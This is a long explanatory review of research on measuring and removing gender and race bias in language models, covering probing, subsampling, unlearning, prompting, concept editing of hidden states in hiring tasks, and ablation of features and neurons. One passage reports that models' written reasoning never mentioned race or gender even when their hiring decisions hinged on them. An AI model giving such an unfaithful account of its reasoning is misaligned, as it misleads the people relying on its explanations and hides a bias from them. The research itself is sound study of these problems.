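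The researchers used description length to measure how easily gender could be extracted from the model's vectors, and expressed the result as a compression rate. A rate of 4 means that the vectors shorten the message containing the gender labels to about a quarter of its length. As a further test after fine-tuning, they froze the model, replaced its classification layer and trained the new one on the original, unbalanced data. If the first round of training had made only the old layer fair, the bias should return.

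The figures are averages over ten runs. "Correlation" measures how closely the gaps follow women's share of each occupation, and "total gap" is the sum of the gaps' absolute values.

| Training data | Extractability | Correlation | Correlation, new layer | Total gap | Total gap, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
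| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling had by far the largest effect on decisions, but it reduced extractability only slightly, by an amount within the variation between runs. With a new layer on top, the correlation rose most of the way back to its level in the original model, and the total gap returned about two-thirds of the way. Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial because the model still supplies the information and only the layer on top has learned not to use it.

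Scrubbing had nearly the opposite effect. It reduced extractability by more than half, and the reduction persisted with the new layer, but the correlation barely changed. Scrubbing had more effect on other measures, including one that compares the correct answers for women and men to whom the system assigns the same occupation. That disparity fell from 9.45 to 4.93. Whether scrubbing worked therefore depends on which kind of unfairness matters.

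A simpler experiment shows that decisions can change when the vectors don't. Orgad and colleagues froze the original RoBERTa and trained only a classification layer, so each biography had the same vector whether they trained on the original or subsampled data, and extractability was 10.12 in both cases. Switching from the original to the subsampled data reduced the correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and the total gap from 3.09 to 1.62, while accuracy rose slightly from 82.4% to 83.1%.

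Fine-tuning without debiasing reduced extractability from 10.12 to 4.12, presumably because predicting occupations doesn't require keeping gender so accessible. The correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. So a large drop in extractability doesn't guarantee fairer decisions, even when it comes from training on the task itself.

A company that trains a classifier on balanced data and keeps using it does treat women and men more equally, even if the debiasing is "superficial." But if another developer takes the supposedly debiased model and trains a new layer on unbalanced data, much of the bias returns.

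### When the vectors and the decisions move together

Orgad and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on coreference and got a different result. They added copies of the training sentences with male and female entities swapped. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences fell from 6.63 to 2.30, and extractability fell from 1.98 to 1.50. When they trained a new layer on the original data, the gap rose to only 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the ordinary model, so most of the improvement was in the model itself.

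Across all the coreference runs, extractability accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap. For occupations, it accounted for only 5% of the variation in the total gap, but 45% after retraining the layer. CEAT, the version of WEAT for hidden states, explained less in both tasks. It gave nearly identical scores to the original, subsampled and scrubbed occupation models. So earlier work probably missed some of the correlation because it used the wrong intrinsic measure.

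The probes also tested for different things in the two tasks. In coreference, Orgad and colleagues hid the pronoun and tested whether the vector for a profession such as "secretary" reveals its stereotypical gender, which is the association that leads the system to the wrong answer. In the biographies, they tested whether the vectors reveal the person's own gender, which the text often states outright. A system can encode that a surgeon is a woman and still classify her correctly as a surgeon, so it is not surprising that extractability predicts unfairness much better in coreference than in the biographies.

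The subsampling result is harder to reconcile with that of Steed and colleagues, who also balanced the biographies but found that RoBERTa's bias stayed about the same. The biases of their balanced and unbalanced models correlated at 0.94. Balancing could have made every bias smaller without lowering that correlation, but this can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because the pattern of biases changed in Orgad and colleagues' experiment.

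Another possible explanation is that Steed and colleagues used biographies with the pronouns already removed. A model can use "she" to learn to correct for other differences between women's and men's biographies, but without pronouns it can rely only on those differences. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues would see this as an argument for giving models information about gender rather than hiding it. The explanation is still a guess, because neither team balanced both versions of the biographies.

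### Unlearning a stereotype before the task

These experiments used models that are small by current standards. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested newer ones: Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini and Gemma-2. They asked each model questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". Their method, fairness-aware concept unlearning, trains the model to even these out by minimising

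$$-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. The third, which is new, penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities, and the fourth keeps the model close to its original behaviour on unrelated questions. Without the third term, Gemma's probability of giving the stereotyped answer fell from 81% to almost zero, which reverses the bias. When the term was included, the two answers had probabilities of 45% and 55%.

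The researchers then used the models for three standard prediction tasks: whether someone earns over $50,000, has a job, or is a good credit risk. They turned each record into text, including the person's sex. In one setup they trained a classifier on vectors from the frozen model, and in the other they fine-tuned the model.

Decisions became fairer in most cases, including 23 of 27 comparisons with fine-tuning. But the improvements were much smaller than the change in the model's answers, where unlearning reduced the difference between the two answers' probabilities by 85% to 93%. Equalised odds, one of the fairness measures, compares error rates for women and men. It fell by a median of 0.015 with frozen models and 0.030 with fine-tuned ones, from starting values mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. In one case, the fine-tuned Llama on credit risk, it rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

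The statistical test that Arzaghi and colleagues used counts only how many comparisons improved, so it doesn't distinguish small gains from large ones. For the fine-tuned models, the result was significant for equalised odds and equal rates of positive predictions, but not for equal accuracy. They also chose which version of each classifier to keep based on its accuracy on the test data, which makes the results somewhat less reliable. They say that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between intrinsic bias and fairness.

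Their most interesting result came from combining unlearning with a change to the task data. They duplicated every record with the sex swapped, so that sex no longer predicted the outcome. For the employment task with frozen models, these were the differences between women's and men's rates of positive predictions:

| Model | Neither | Unlearning only | Swapped records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
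| Llama | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| Gemma | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Phi | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.073 | 0.016 |

Either step alone did little, but together they removed about four-fifths of the difference. With fine-tuned models, adding unlearning to the swapped records made almost no difference on this task. The pattern fits the idea that a system needs both the information and a reason to use it. Removing either one should then have been enough, but possibly each step was incomplete by itself. The large combined effect is also specific to this task, since the two steps together changed the income predictions much less.

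### Prompting, with no later training

Many people now adapt a language model by writing a prompt, which contains instructions and sometimes a few worked examples, instead of training it. The sceptical argument does not apply in this case, because there is no later training to override what the model learned before.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on WinoBias. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model picked it as the answer when the sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". They calculated this score once from the model's plain continuation of the text and once from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For the smaller Llama model, the correlation stayed at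 or above 0.90 when they added up to 100 examples to the prompt, including examples that contradicted the stereotypes.

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies found weaker links partly because they measured bias differently before and after adaptation. Using the same measure twice removes that problem, but it also makes a high correlation much more likely, because the weights, sentences and occupations were the same and only the wording of the question changed. The correlation also doesn't measure the amount of bias. In the larger Llama model, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, although the pattern across occupations stayed the same. The researchers make no causal claim, and they did not debias a model's weights to see whether its prompted answers would change.

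The prompting experiments show that behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed. Putting counter-stereotypes such as "most flutists are men, and most drummers are women" before each question reduced the smaller Llama's average bias from 27.8% to 9.3%, and the correlation with its original biases fell to −0.47. Neutral statements like "all people are alive" had no such effect. But a similar prompt, with "all" in place of "most", left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon, and the more usual instructions to avoid bias hardly helped. A prompt also changes the hidden states, so these results don't show that behaviour changed while the model's representations of the sentences stayed the same.

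### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much training follows the debiasing and what that training rewards. There are hundreds of thousands of biographies, and gendered patterns help a model perform the task it is trained on. RoBERTa learned much the same biases from them with or without pre-training. When Steed and colleagues removed identity terms from the toxicity data, the model kept the associations it had learned for those terms in pre-training. Jin and colleagues' debiasing lasted best when the dataset used for later training resembled the one used for debiasing.

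Researchers also use "intrinsic bias" to mean different things. A WEAT score compares a few dozen word vectors, extractability covers everything a probe can find, and the newer studies use the probabilities of a model's answers. Those probabilities are already a kind of behaviour, so they unsurprisingly predict other behaviour better. Even a strong correlation between the two can't show that editing the vectors would change behaviour.

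Search by similarity has no later training stage, but a system that passes the documents it finds to a language model has a second source of bias. This is why a neutral embedding wasn't always best in the systems that Kim and colleagues studied. As a simplified example, suppose the bias of the final answers is $B=b+s\,e$, where $e$ is the bias of the embedding, $b$ is the bias the language model adds and $s$ is how strongly the language model responds to the documents it receives. If $b=0.3$ and $s=0.5$, a neutral embedding leaves a bias of 0.3, and only an embedding with a bias of −0.6, opposite to the language model's, brings the total to zero. If $s$ is close to zero, no change to the embedding would help. The embedding does affect decisions in such a system, but a developer has to measure the final answers to know in which direction to correct the embedding, and by how much.

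## Whether decisions change when group information is removed from a running model

An engineer can also edit the hidden states of a trained model while it is running. The model is not trained further after the edit, so it cannot relearn the information that was removed. The effect on its decisions then depends on whether it was using that information.

### Erasing a property and watching the output

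Elazar and colleagues designed amnesic probing, the method behind the earlier results on parts of speech and phrase boundaries, to test whether a model uses a given property. They used INLP to erase the property from BERT's vectors and had the rest of the model make predictions from what was left. If those predictions got worse, the model had probably been using the property.

Removing anything at all from a vector can do damage, though. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and its word-prediction accuracy was about 94% before any edit:

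| Erased property | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing it | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (subject, object and so on) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

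Erasing fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing 585 random directions, so BERT evidently relied on them. Erasing grammatical relations lowered accuracy even further, but the evidence that BERT relied on them is weaker because removing 738 random directions lowered it nearly as much. A second control restored the erased property as an extra input and retrained the layers after the edit. Accuracy recovered to over 92% for every other property but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing them had removed other information too.

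A model may also use a property for some inputs and not for others. In the table's results, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The effect is tiny, but it means that a finding that a model doesn't use a property applies only to the inputs tested. The choice of inputs matters much more in hiring.

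### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide whom to interview for IT jobs. They varied the name and pronouns on 111 real résumés, so that the same résumé could belong to a Black or White woman or man. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate, one of which also explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates, averaged over the four instructions.

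With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps were about 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias persisted when the researchers cut every phrase about diversity from Meta's text.

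Asking the three commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. Since the résumés and the anti-bias instructions stayed the same, the models presumably encoded race and gender all along and used them only in some contexts.

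Later audits mostly confirm the direction of the bias but not its size. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Every newer model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. The prompts gave the firm and the location but no text about company culture, which may be why the gaps were smaller. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which reuses Karvonen and Marks's résumés, reports no significant differences between groups.

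Most of this bias seems to come from alignment training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after that training. The advantage for female and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. So the bias that Karvonen and Marks set out to remove differs from the stereotype that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in word vectors, and for race it is in the opposite direction to discrimination by human employers. An edit that hides the candidate's group should counteract a bias in either direction, but an edit for race and gender probably would not remove the penalty for disability.

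Other studies also find that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a bias towards women in five models in a Japanese setting, which persisted when the models were told to disregard name and gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such instructions with prompts that omit race and gender. The instructions mostly reduced the gaps between groups, but they moved the models' answers further from those the same models gave when race and gender were omitted. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that the information has stopped affecting a model's answers.

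### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks's alternative to instructions is affine concept editing, which gives every hidden state the same neutral position between two groups. They work out the positions from a separate set of short, machine-written decision scenarios, not from the résumés. For each layer, and for race and gender separately, the procedure is as follows:

1. Average the hidden states over all tokens in the texts about each group. For race, call the two averages $r_+$ (White) and $r_-$ (Black).
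2. Subtract one from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that coordinates that always vary a lot don't dominate. Then scale the result to length 1:

$$\tilde d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde d}{|\tilde d|}$$

The constant $\epsilon=0.0001$ only prevents division by zero.

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along $u$:

$$b=\tfrac12\,(r_+\cdot u+r_-\cdot u)$$

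4. While the model reads a prompt, move every hidden state $v$ to the midpoints for race and gender:

$$v'=v-\sum_{d\,\in\,\{\text{race},\,\text{gender}\}}(v\cdot u_d-b_d)\,u_d$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the White average lies at 9 on the race direction and the Black average at 7, so the midpoint is 8. The edit moves hidden states at 9.4 and 6.5 to 8 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. Deleting the direction, as INLP does, would move both to 0, a value the later layers rarely receive. Karvonen and Marks first tried deletion, which worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

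The edit doesn't have LEACE's guarantee. The rescaling in step 2 generally makes $u$ point in a somewhat different direction from $r_+-r_-$, so the groups' averages can still differ after the edit, and a linear probe might still tell the groups apart.

### What the edit changed

In the realistic settings, the edit reduced the gaps in all four open models, typically to under 1 point and always below 2.5. It did so on real résumés in long prompts, although the directions came from short synthetic texts.

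The edit also worked when the model had to infer race from a college affiliation. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly White and of roughly similar standing. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit again removed most of the gap. The colleges may differ in other ways that matter to an employer. But the race direction came from texts that signalled race mainly through names, and removing it still shrank the gap, which suggests that the models were reacting at least partly to race.

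To check for damage, the researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. They also recorded the overall interview rate, shown here for the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
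| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit lowered MMLU scores by 0.10 to 3.71 points. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but this can hardly explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing race and gender gaps of 12 points each would raise the average by at most 12 points, even if everyone ended up at the rate of the most favoured group. The edit probably also made this model more lenient.

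These experiments give much more evidence about what the models do than about what they know. MMLU doesn't test whether a model still knows which names usually belong to women. Karvonen and Marks don't claim to have erased race or gender, and they expect that an edited model might still hold the usual associations with "nurse". They don't report probing the edited hidden states, and their main results include no comparison with random directions.

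### A race subspace that depended on the prompt

A similar approach had given weaker results earlier in 2025. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made university admissions and hiring decisions about fictional applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma's bias was in the opposite direction from that of the larger models. It admitted 62% of White applicants and about 50% of Black applicants with the same qualifications.

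They measured bias by giving each set of qualifications $q_i$ to an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White applicant and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no):

$$\mathrm{BiasScore}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(\{D(q_i,r)\mid r\in\text{races}\}\big)$$

The score is 0 if race never makes a difference and 50 if the model always accepts two of the four and rejects the other two.

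Nguyen and Tan didn't average hidden states to find race. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a whole subspace by swapping. Take two applicants, $s$ and $t$, with hidden states $H(s)$ and $H(t)$. For a candidate subspace $R$, replace the part of $H(t)$ inside $R$ with the corresponding part of $H(s)$:

$$H(t)'=P_R^{\perp}H(t)+P_R\,H(s)$$

Here $P_R$ keeps only the part of a vector inside $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps the rest. Training adjusts $R$ so that the model decides as it would if applicant $t$ had the name of $s$ but kept their own qualifications. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and swapping the part of the vector inside it produced the intended decision in about 85% of test cases. For LLaMA, 1,000 of 3,072 dimensions achieved at most 72%.

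To reduce bias, they either replaced the race part with its average over all applicants or deleted it. These are the results for Gemma, with the change in the overall acceptance rate in percentage points:

| Intervention | Admissions: bias | Admissions: acceptance | Hiring: bias | Hiring: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.60 | −25.2 | 20.34 | −20.3 |
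| Averaging the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.0 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Deleting the race subspace | 2.60 | +7.6 | 0.00 | −64.4 |
| Deleting a random subspace | 0.00 | −55.4 | 0.00 | −64.4 |

The zeros are failures because Gemma rejected everyone in those cases. Averaging was the only method that worked for both tasks, reducing bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Averaging the entire hidden state at the same layer left the admissions score at 11.94 and raised the hiring score to 29.30, so the choice of subspace mattered.

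The subspace didn't transfer well. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging the subspace reduced the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the subspace reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire hidden state did about as well. The subspace learned from admissions did help with hiring, where the score fell from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting a random subspace also reduced it to 3.95. For LLaMA, the method reduced bias by 32% in admissions, failed in hiring and didn't meaningfully transfer.

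Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and took their directions from a different dataset partly to test for it. Their directions may have transferred better for several reasons. Distributed alignment search learns from the decisions themselves, which all use one prompt format, so its 500 dimensions could easily capture features of that format. Averages over many texts are less likely to capture them. Karvonen and Marks also used much larger models and edited every layer and token, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token at one layer. Neither team tested these factors one at a time.

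### One direction, or many?

Yan, Wu and Le tested single directions outside hiring, and unlike Karvonen and Marks they compared them with random ones. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), they had models recommend five films after a conversation that hinted at the user's race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for such conversations and for matched neutral ones, and used the result as a direction $u$. The edit is

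$$h'=(I-\alpha\,uu^{\top})\,h$$

In Qwen3-8B, editing the race direction with $\alpha=5$ lowered the share of films associated with the user's racial group by 9 to 13 percentage points, while editing a random direction had almost no effect. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the direction, but $\alpha=5$ turns a component of 1 into −4, which pushes the model the opposite way. The result therefore shows that the direction influences the recommendations, but not that removing it would be enough to change them.

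The edits were also not very selective. In 18 tests with hints about two attributes, recommendations related to the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven, and those related to the other attribute stayed the same in only three of the seven. In Mistral, editing gender left race-related recommendations unchanged, but in Qwen3-8B, editing race reduced age-related recommendations almost as much as race-related ones. Yan and colleagues add that mentioning Kwanzaa also introduces a topic of conversation, so the direction may partly represent the topic and not the user's race. They didn't check whether a probe could still read the attribute after the edit. They also warn that removing age could prevent useful recommendations, such as suitable films for a child.

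An even narrower approach looks for a single feature with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in Gemma-2 that responds to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine and incarceration. When they asked the 2B model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. The method was less successful when the models assessed real clinical notes. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions and found no single race feature. Approval rates in ordinary decisions were practically equal, even though the models' hidden states clearly distinguished Black-sounding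 from White-sounding names.

Single neurons have proved to be poor targets. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, searched GPT-2 Small for neurons that respond more to stereotyped sentences than to counter-stereotyped or unrelated ones. If a neuron's activations for the three versions are $a_s$, $a_a$ and $a_r$, its score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{a_s}{a_a}+\frac{a_s}{a_r}\right)$$

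Some neurons scored in the hundreds of thousands, but such scores may mean little because a ratio becomes very large whenever its denominator is close to zero. Switching off the top 100 neurons of each type one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotyped sentences by 0.03% or less on average, and made them more likely in 41% to 51% of cases.

D'Souza then trained a probe to tell stereotyped from counter-stereotyped sentences, with 73% accuracy for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B, and identified the neurons that contributed most to that accuracy. Removing about 5% of the neurons lowered the probe's accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the most important neurons, the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence barely changed, from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama. (50% would mean no preference.) D'Souza had used the same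 probe to select the neurons, so a newly trained probe might still have succeeded after their removal.

D'Souza's explanation is that the stereotype is a direction spread across many neurons, so the remaining ones still carry it. This would also reconcile the result with Karvonen and Marks's, since a direction can combine thousands of coordinates, none of which matters much alone. How researchers choose the neurons matters too. Veloso and Schütze selected those that contributed most to stereotyped predictions, rather than those most useful to a probe, and switching them off changed the model's behaviour considerably. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) selects neurons by the size of their response to a change of demographic group, ignoring its sign. Switching off more of them didn't reduce the bias steadily and sometimes reversed it. Even when neurons influence a decision, an engineer needs to know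 in which direction each one shifts it.

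## Whether stereotypes can be removed without removing facts

Switching off neurons or features can change a model's decisions, but it may also remove knowledge the model should keep. Researchers have reported opposite results on how much is lost, partly because they define knowledge differently.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The simplest kind is word meaning, or factual gender. A model can keep this and still treat the gender of an unnamed nurse as unknown, so an engineer could in principle remove the stereotype without removing the meaning.

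A model can also infer a person's group from their name. It needs to do this to choose the right pronoun for Mary, but a name only makes a gender likely. Both men and women are called Kelly and Jamie, for example. Veloso and Schütze count the gender associated with a name as factual in their benchmark GKnow, but concede that guessing someone's gender from a name can be inaccurate.

Stereotypes are hardest to separate from facts when they match true statistics about groups. Women make up 92% of dental assistants in the US labour figures that Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) use in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*. The stereotype that a dental assistant is a "she" contains the same association between women and the job. Associations like this are why the word vectors of 2016 correlated with job statistics. If an edit makes "he" and "she" equally likely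 after "The dental assistant said that", the model no longer expresses the statistic in that sentence. It may still give the right figure when asked, if the edit left the information somewhere the model can use it. An edit that removed every trace of the association would remove the fact along with the stereotype.

### Measuring the loss of word meaning

Most bias tests check only whether a model is neutral. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, built a benchmark that also tests factual gender. It has 1,522 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit that give no clue to a person's gender and 984 that do. Each has a blank where a gendered word stood. For sentence $n$, let $p_n^{m}$ and $p_n^{f}$ be the probabilities that the model gives to its likeliest male and female words. The average gap is

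$$G=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|p_n^{m}-p_n^{f}\right|$$

The factual score is $G$ on the sentences with a clue, where the gap should be large. The neutral score is $1-G$ on the others, where it should be small. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A human annotator reached a combined score of 93.9 out of 100. These are the results for BERT and RoBERTa:

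| Model and debiasing method | Factual | Neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| BERT, training on gender-swapped text | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BERT, Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |
| BERT, projection of hidden states | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| RoBERTa, none | 58.0 | 73.4 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa, projection of hidden states | 53.5 | 80.3 | 64.2 |

Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which the model treats the genders most differently, then trains the model to reduce the difference. It produced the most neutral BERT model in the table, but that model also retained the least factual gender information. Projection removed little of that information, but it did not make BERT more neutral.

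The factual score is flawed because it uses an absolute value, which removes the information about which gender the model picked. A model that confidently chose "he" for a sister would score well, so a lower score means less confidence rather than more mistakes. Zakizadeh and colleagues conclude that the debiased models mostly lost confidence. BERT's first guess was a gendered word in 80% of the sentences with a clue before training on gender-swapped text, and in 71% afterward.

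A model can also look fair because it is bad at the task. When a model gives all gendered words a low probability, the gap between the probabilities of male and female words is also small. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had a neutral score of 93.6 without any debiasing, but its factual score was 30.1, and its first guess was a gendered word only 58% of the time.

### Shared circuits and neurons

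GKnow specifies the expected answer, which avoids the problem with absolute values. Veloso and Schütze first used it to compare circuits, which are small sets of a model's internal connections that can do a task without the rest. To find a circuit, they estimated how much the output would change if each connection carried the value it has for a contrasting prompt, then looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

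The circuits for stereotypes and for facts were largely interchangeable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit that assigns a gender to phrases like "nurturing person" fully reproduced the model's behaviour when the prompt contained a gendered pronoun instead. Circuits for words like "sister" also recovered most of the model's behaviour on stereotyped prompts.

Some of this overlap was to be expected, because both tasks end in the same few answers, such as "female" or "she", and so need the components that produce those words. One neuron in Olmo-7b, for example, makes "spokesman" and "handsome" more likely and "she" and "her" less likely. It contributes to pronoun predictions whether the gender comes from a word's meaning, a name or a stereotype. Finding such a neuron tells us little about where the model stores its association between nurses and women. But switching it off would still affect both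 tasks, which is the practical problem for anyone who debiases by ablation.

The table shows how large the problem was in Llama when Veloso and Schütze switched off the neurons behind its stereotyped answers. It gives the average probability Llama assigned to the stereotyped or factually correct answer. StereoSet is an older bias benchmark whose sentences each have a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a nonsensical completion.

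| Answer | No ablation | 10 neurons off | 50 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, GKnow | 67.7% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
| Factual, GKnow | 91.5% | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| Stereotyped, StereoSet | 65.3% | 64.1% | 62.6% |

The ablation was somewhat selective. Turning off 10 neurons lowered the stereotyped answer by three times as many percentage points as the factual one. Turning off 50 lowered it by less than twice as many, so each further point of reduction in stereotyping came with a greater loss of factual knowledge.

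Most of the probability that the stereotyped answer lost went to neutral words like "they" and "person", which rose from 3.4% to 29.2%. The probability of the opposite gender fell from 28.9% to 23.8%. This shift is reasonable for a sentence about a nurse. But on the factual prompts, the probability of the wrong gender rose from 7.2% to 12.4%. StereoSet would not have revealed this damage. It has no separate test of factual gender, and its scores moved slightly in the desired direction, though not by a statistically significant amount on 104 sentences.

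### Features in place of neurons

A neuron is a poor unit for surgery if it does several jobs at once. The features of a sparse autoencoder, which Ahsan and Wallace used to study race in medical models, offer a different unit. Researchers train the autoencoder on a finished model's hidden states, and it writes each hidden state $h$ as a sum of directions $d_i$:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, and the number $f_i$ measures how active feature $i$ is. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild $h$ accurately while keeping almost all of the $f_i$ at zero. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as legal language or mentions of a country. Researchers switch off a feature by setting $f_i$ to zero, which subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the hidden state. This can change thousands of coordinates slightly, whereas ablating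 a neuron replaces a single number.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used such features to test whether bias can be removed without impairing a model's ability to recognize groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to label each one. For the 400 names, the labels were races or genders, and the right answers were known. For the 41 professions, the model had to choose a race, a gender or a level of education.

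They selected up to 100 features per layer in two main ways. Attribution picks features with a large effect on the answer $y$, which they estimated from gradients:

$$\mathrm{IE}(f)=\log p(y\mid f)-\log p(y\mid f=0)$$

Correlation picks features that are active whenever a particular group is present, whether or not they affect the answer. Shan and Mueller measured bias by how far the model's distribution of labels $P$ lies from a reference distribution $R$:

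$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Shan and Mueller removed the features that most affected which race the model assigned to names. This reduced racial bias on professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by only 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. They conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on separate mechanisms.

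The other edits worked much less well. Switching off only the features both methods selected kept accuracy on names but could raise racial bias by over 95%. Removing features that correlated with race in the profession task reduced name accuracy by 14.5% and hardly reduced bias. The 34.2% figure is therefore the best of several attempts, and a developer applying the method to a new problem should probably expect less. Even the best edit increased racial bias for some professions, such as janitor and carpenter, while reducing it for engineers and developers.

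For education, attribution raised the bias score by 75.5%. The model began to answer "Bachelor's" regardless of the profession, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Its answers for counsellors, for example, shifted from mostly master's degrees to mostly bachelor's degrees. Removing the correlated features instead lowered the score by 30.7% and brought the answers closer to real US figures, so an edit can make a model's answers either more or less factual.

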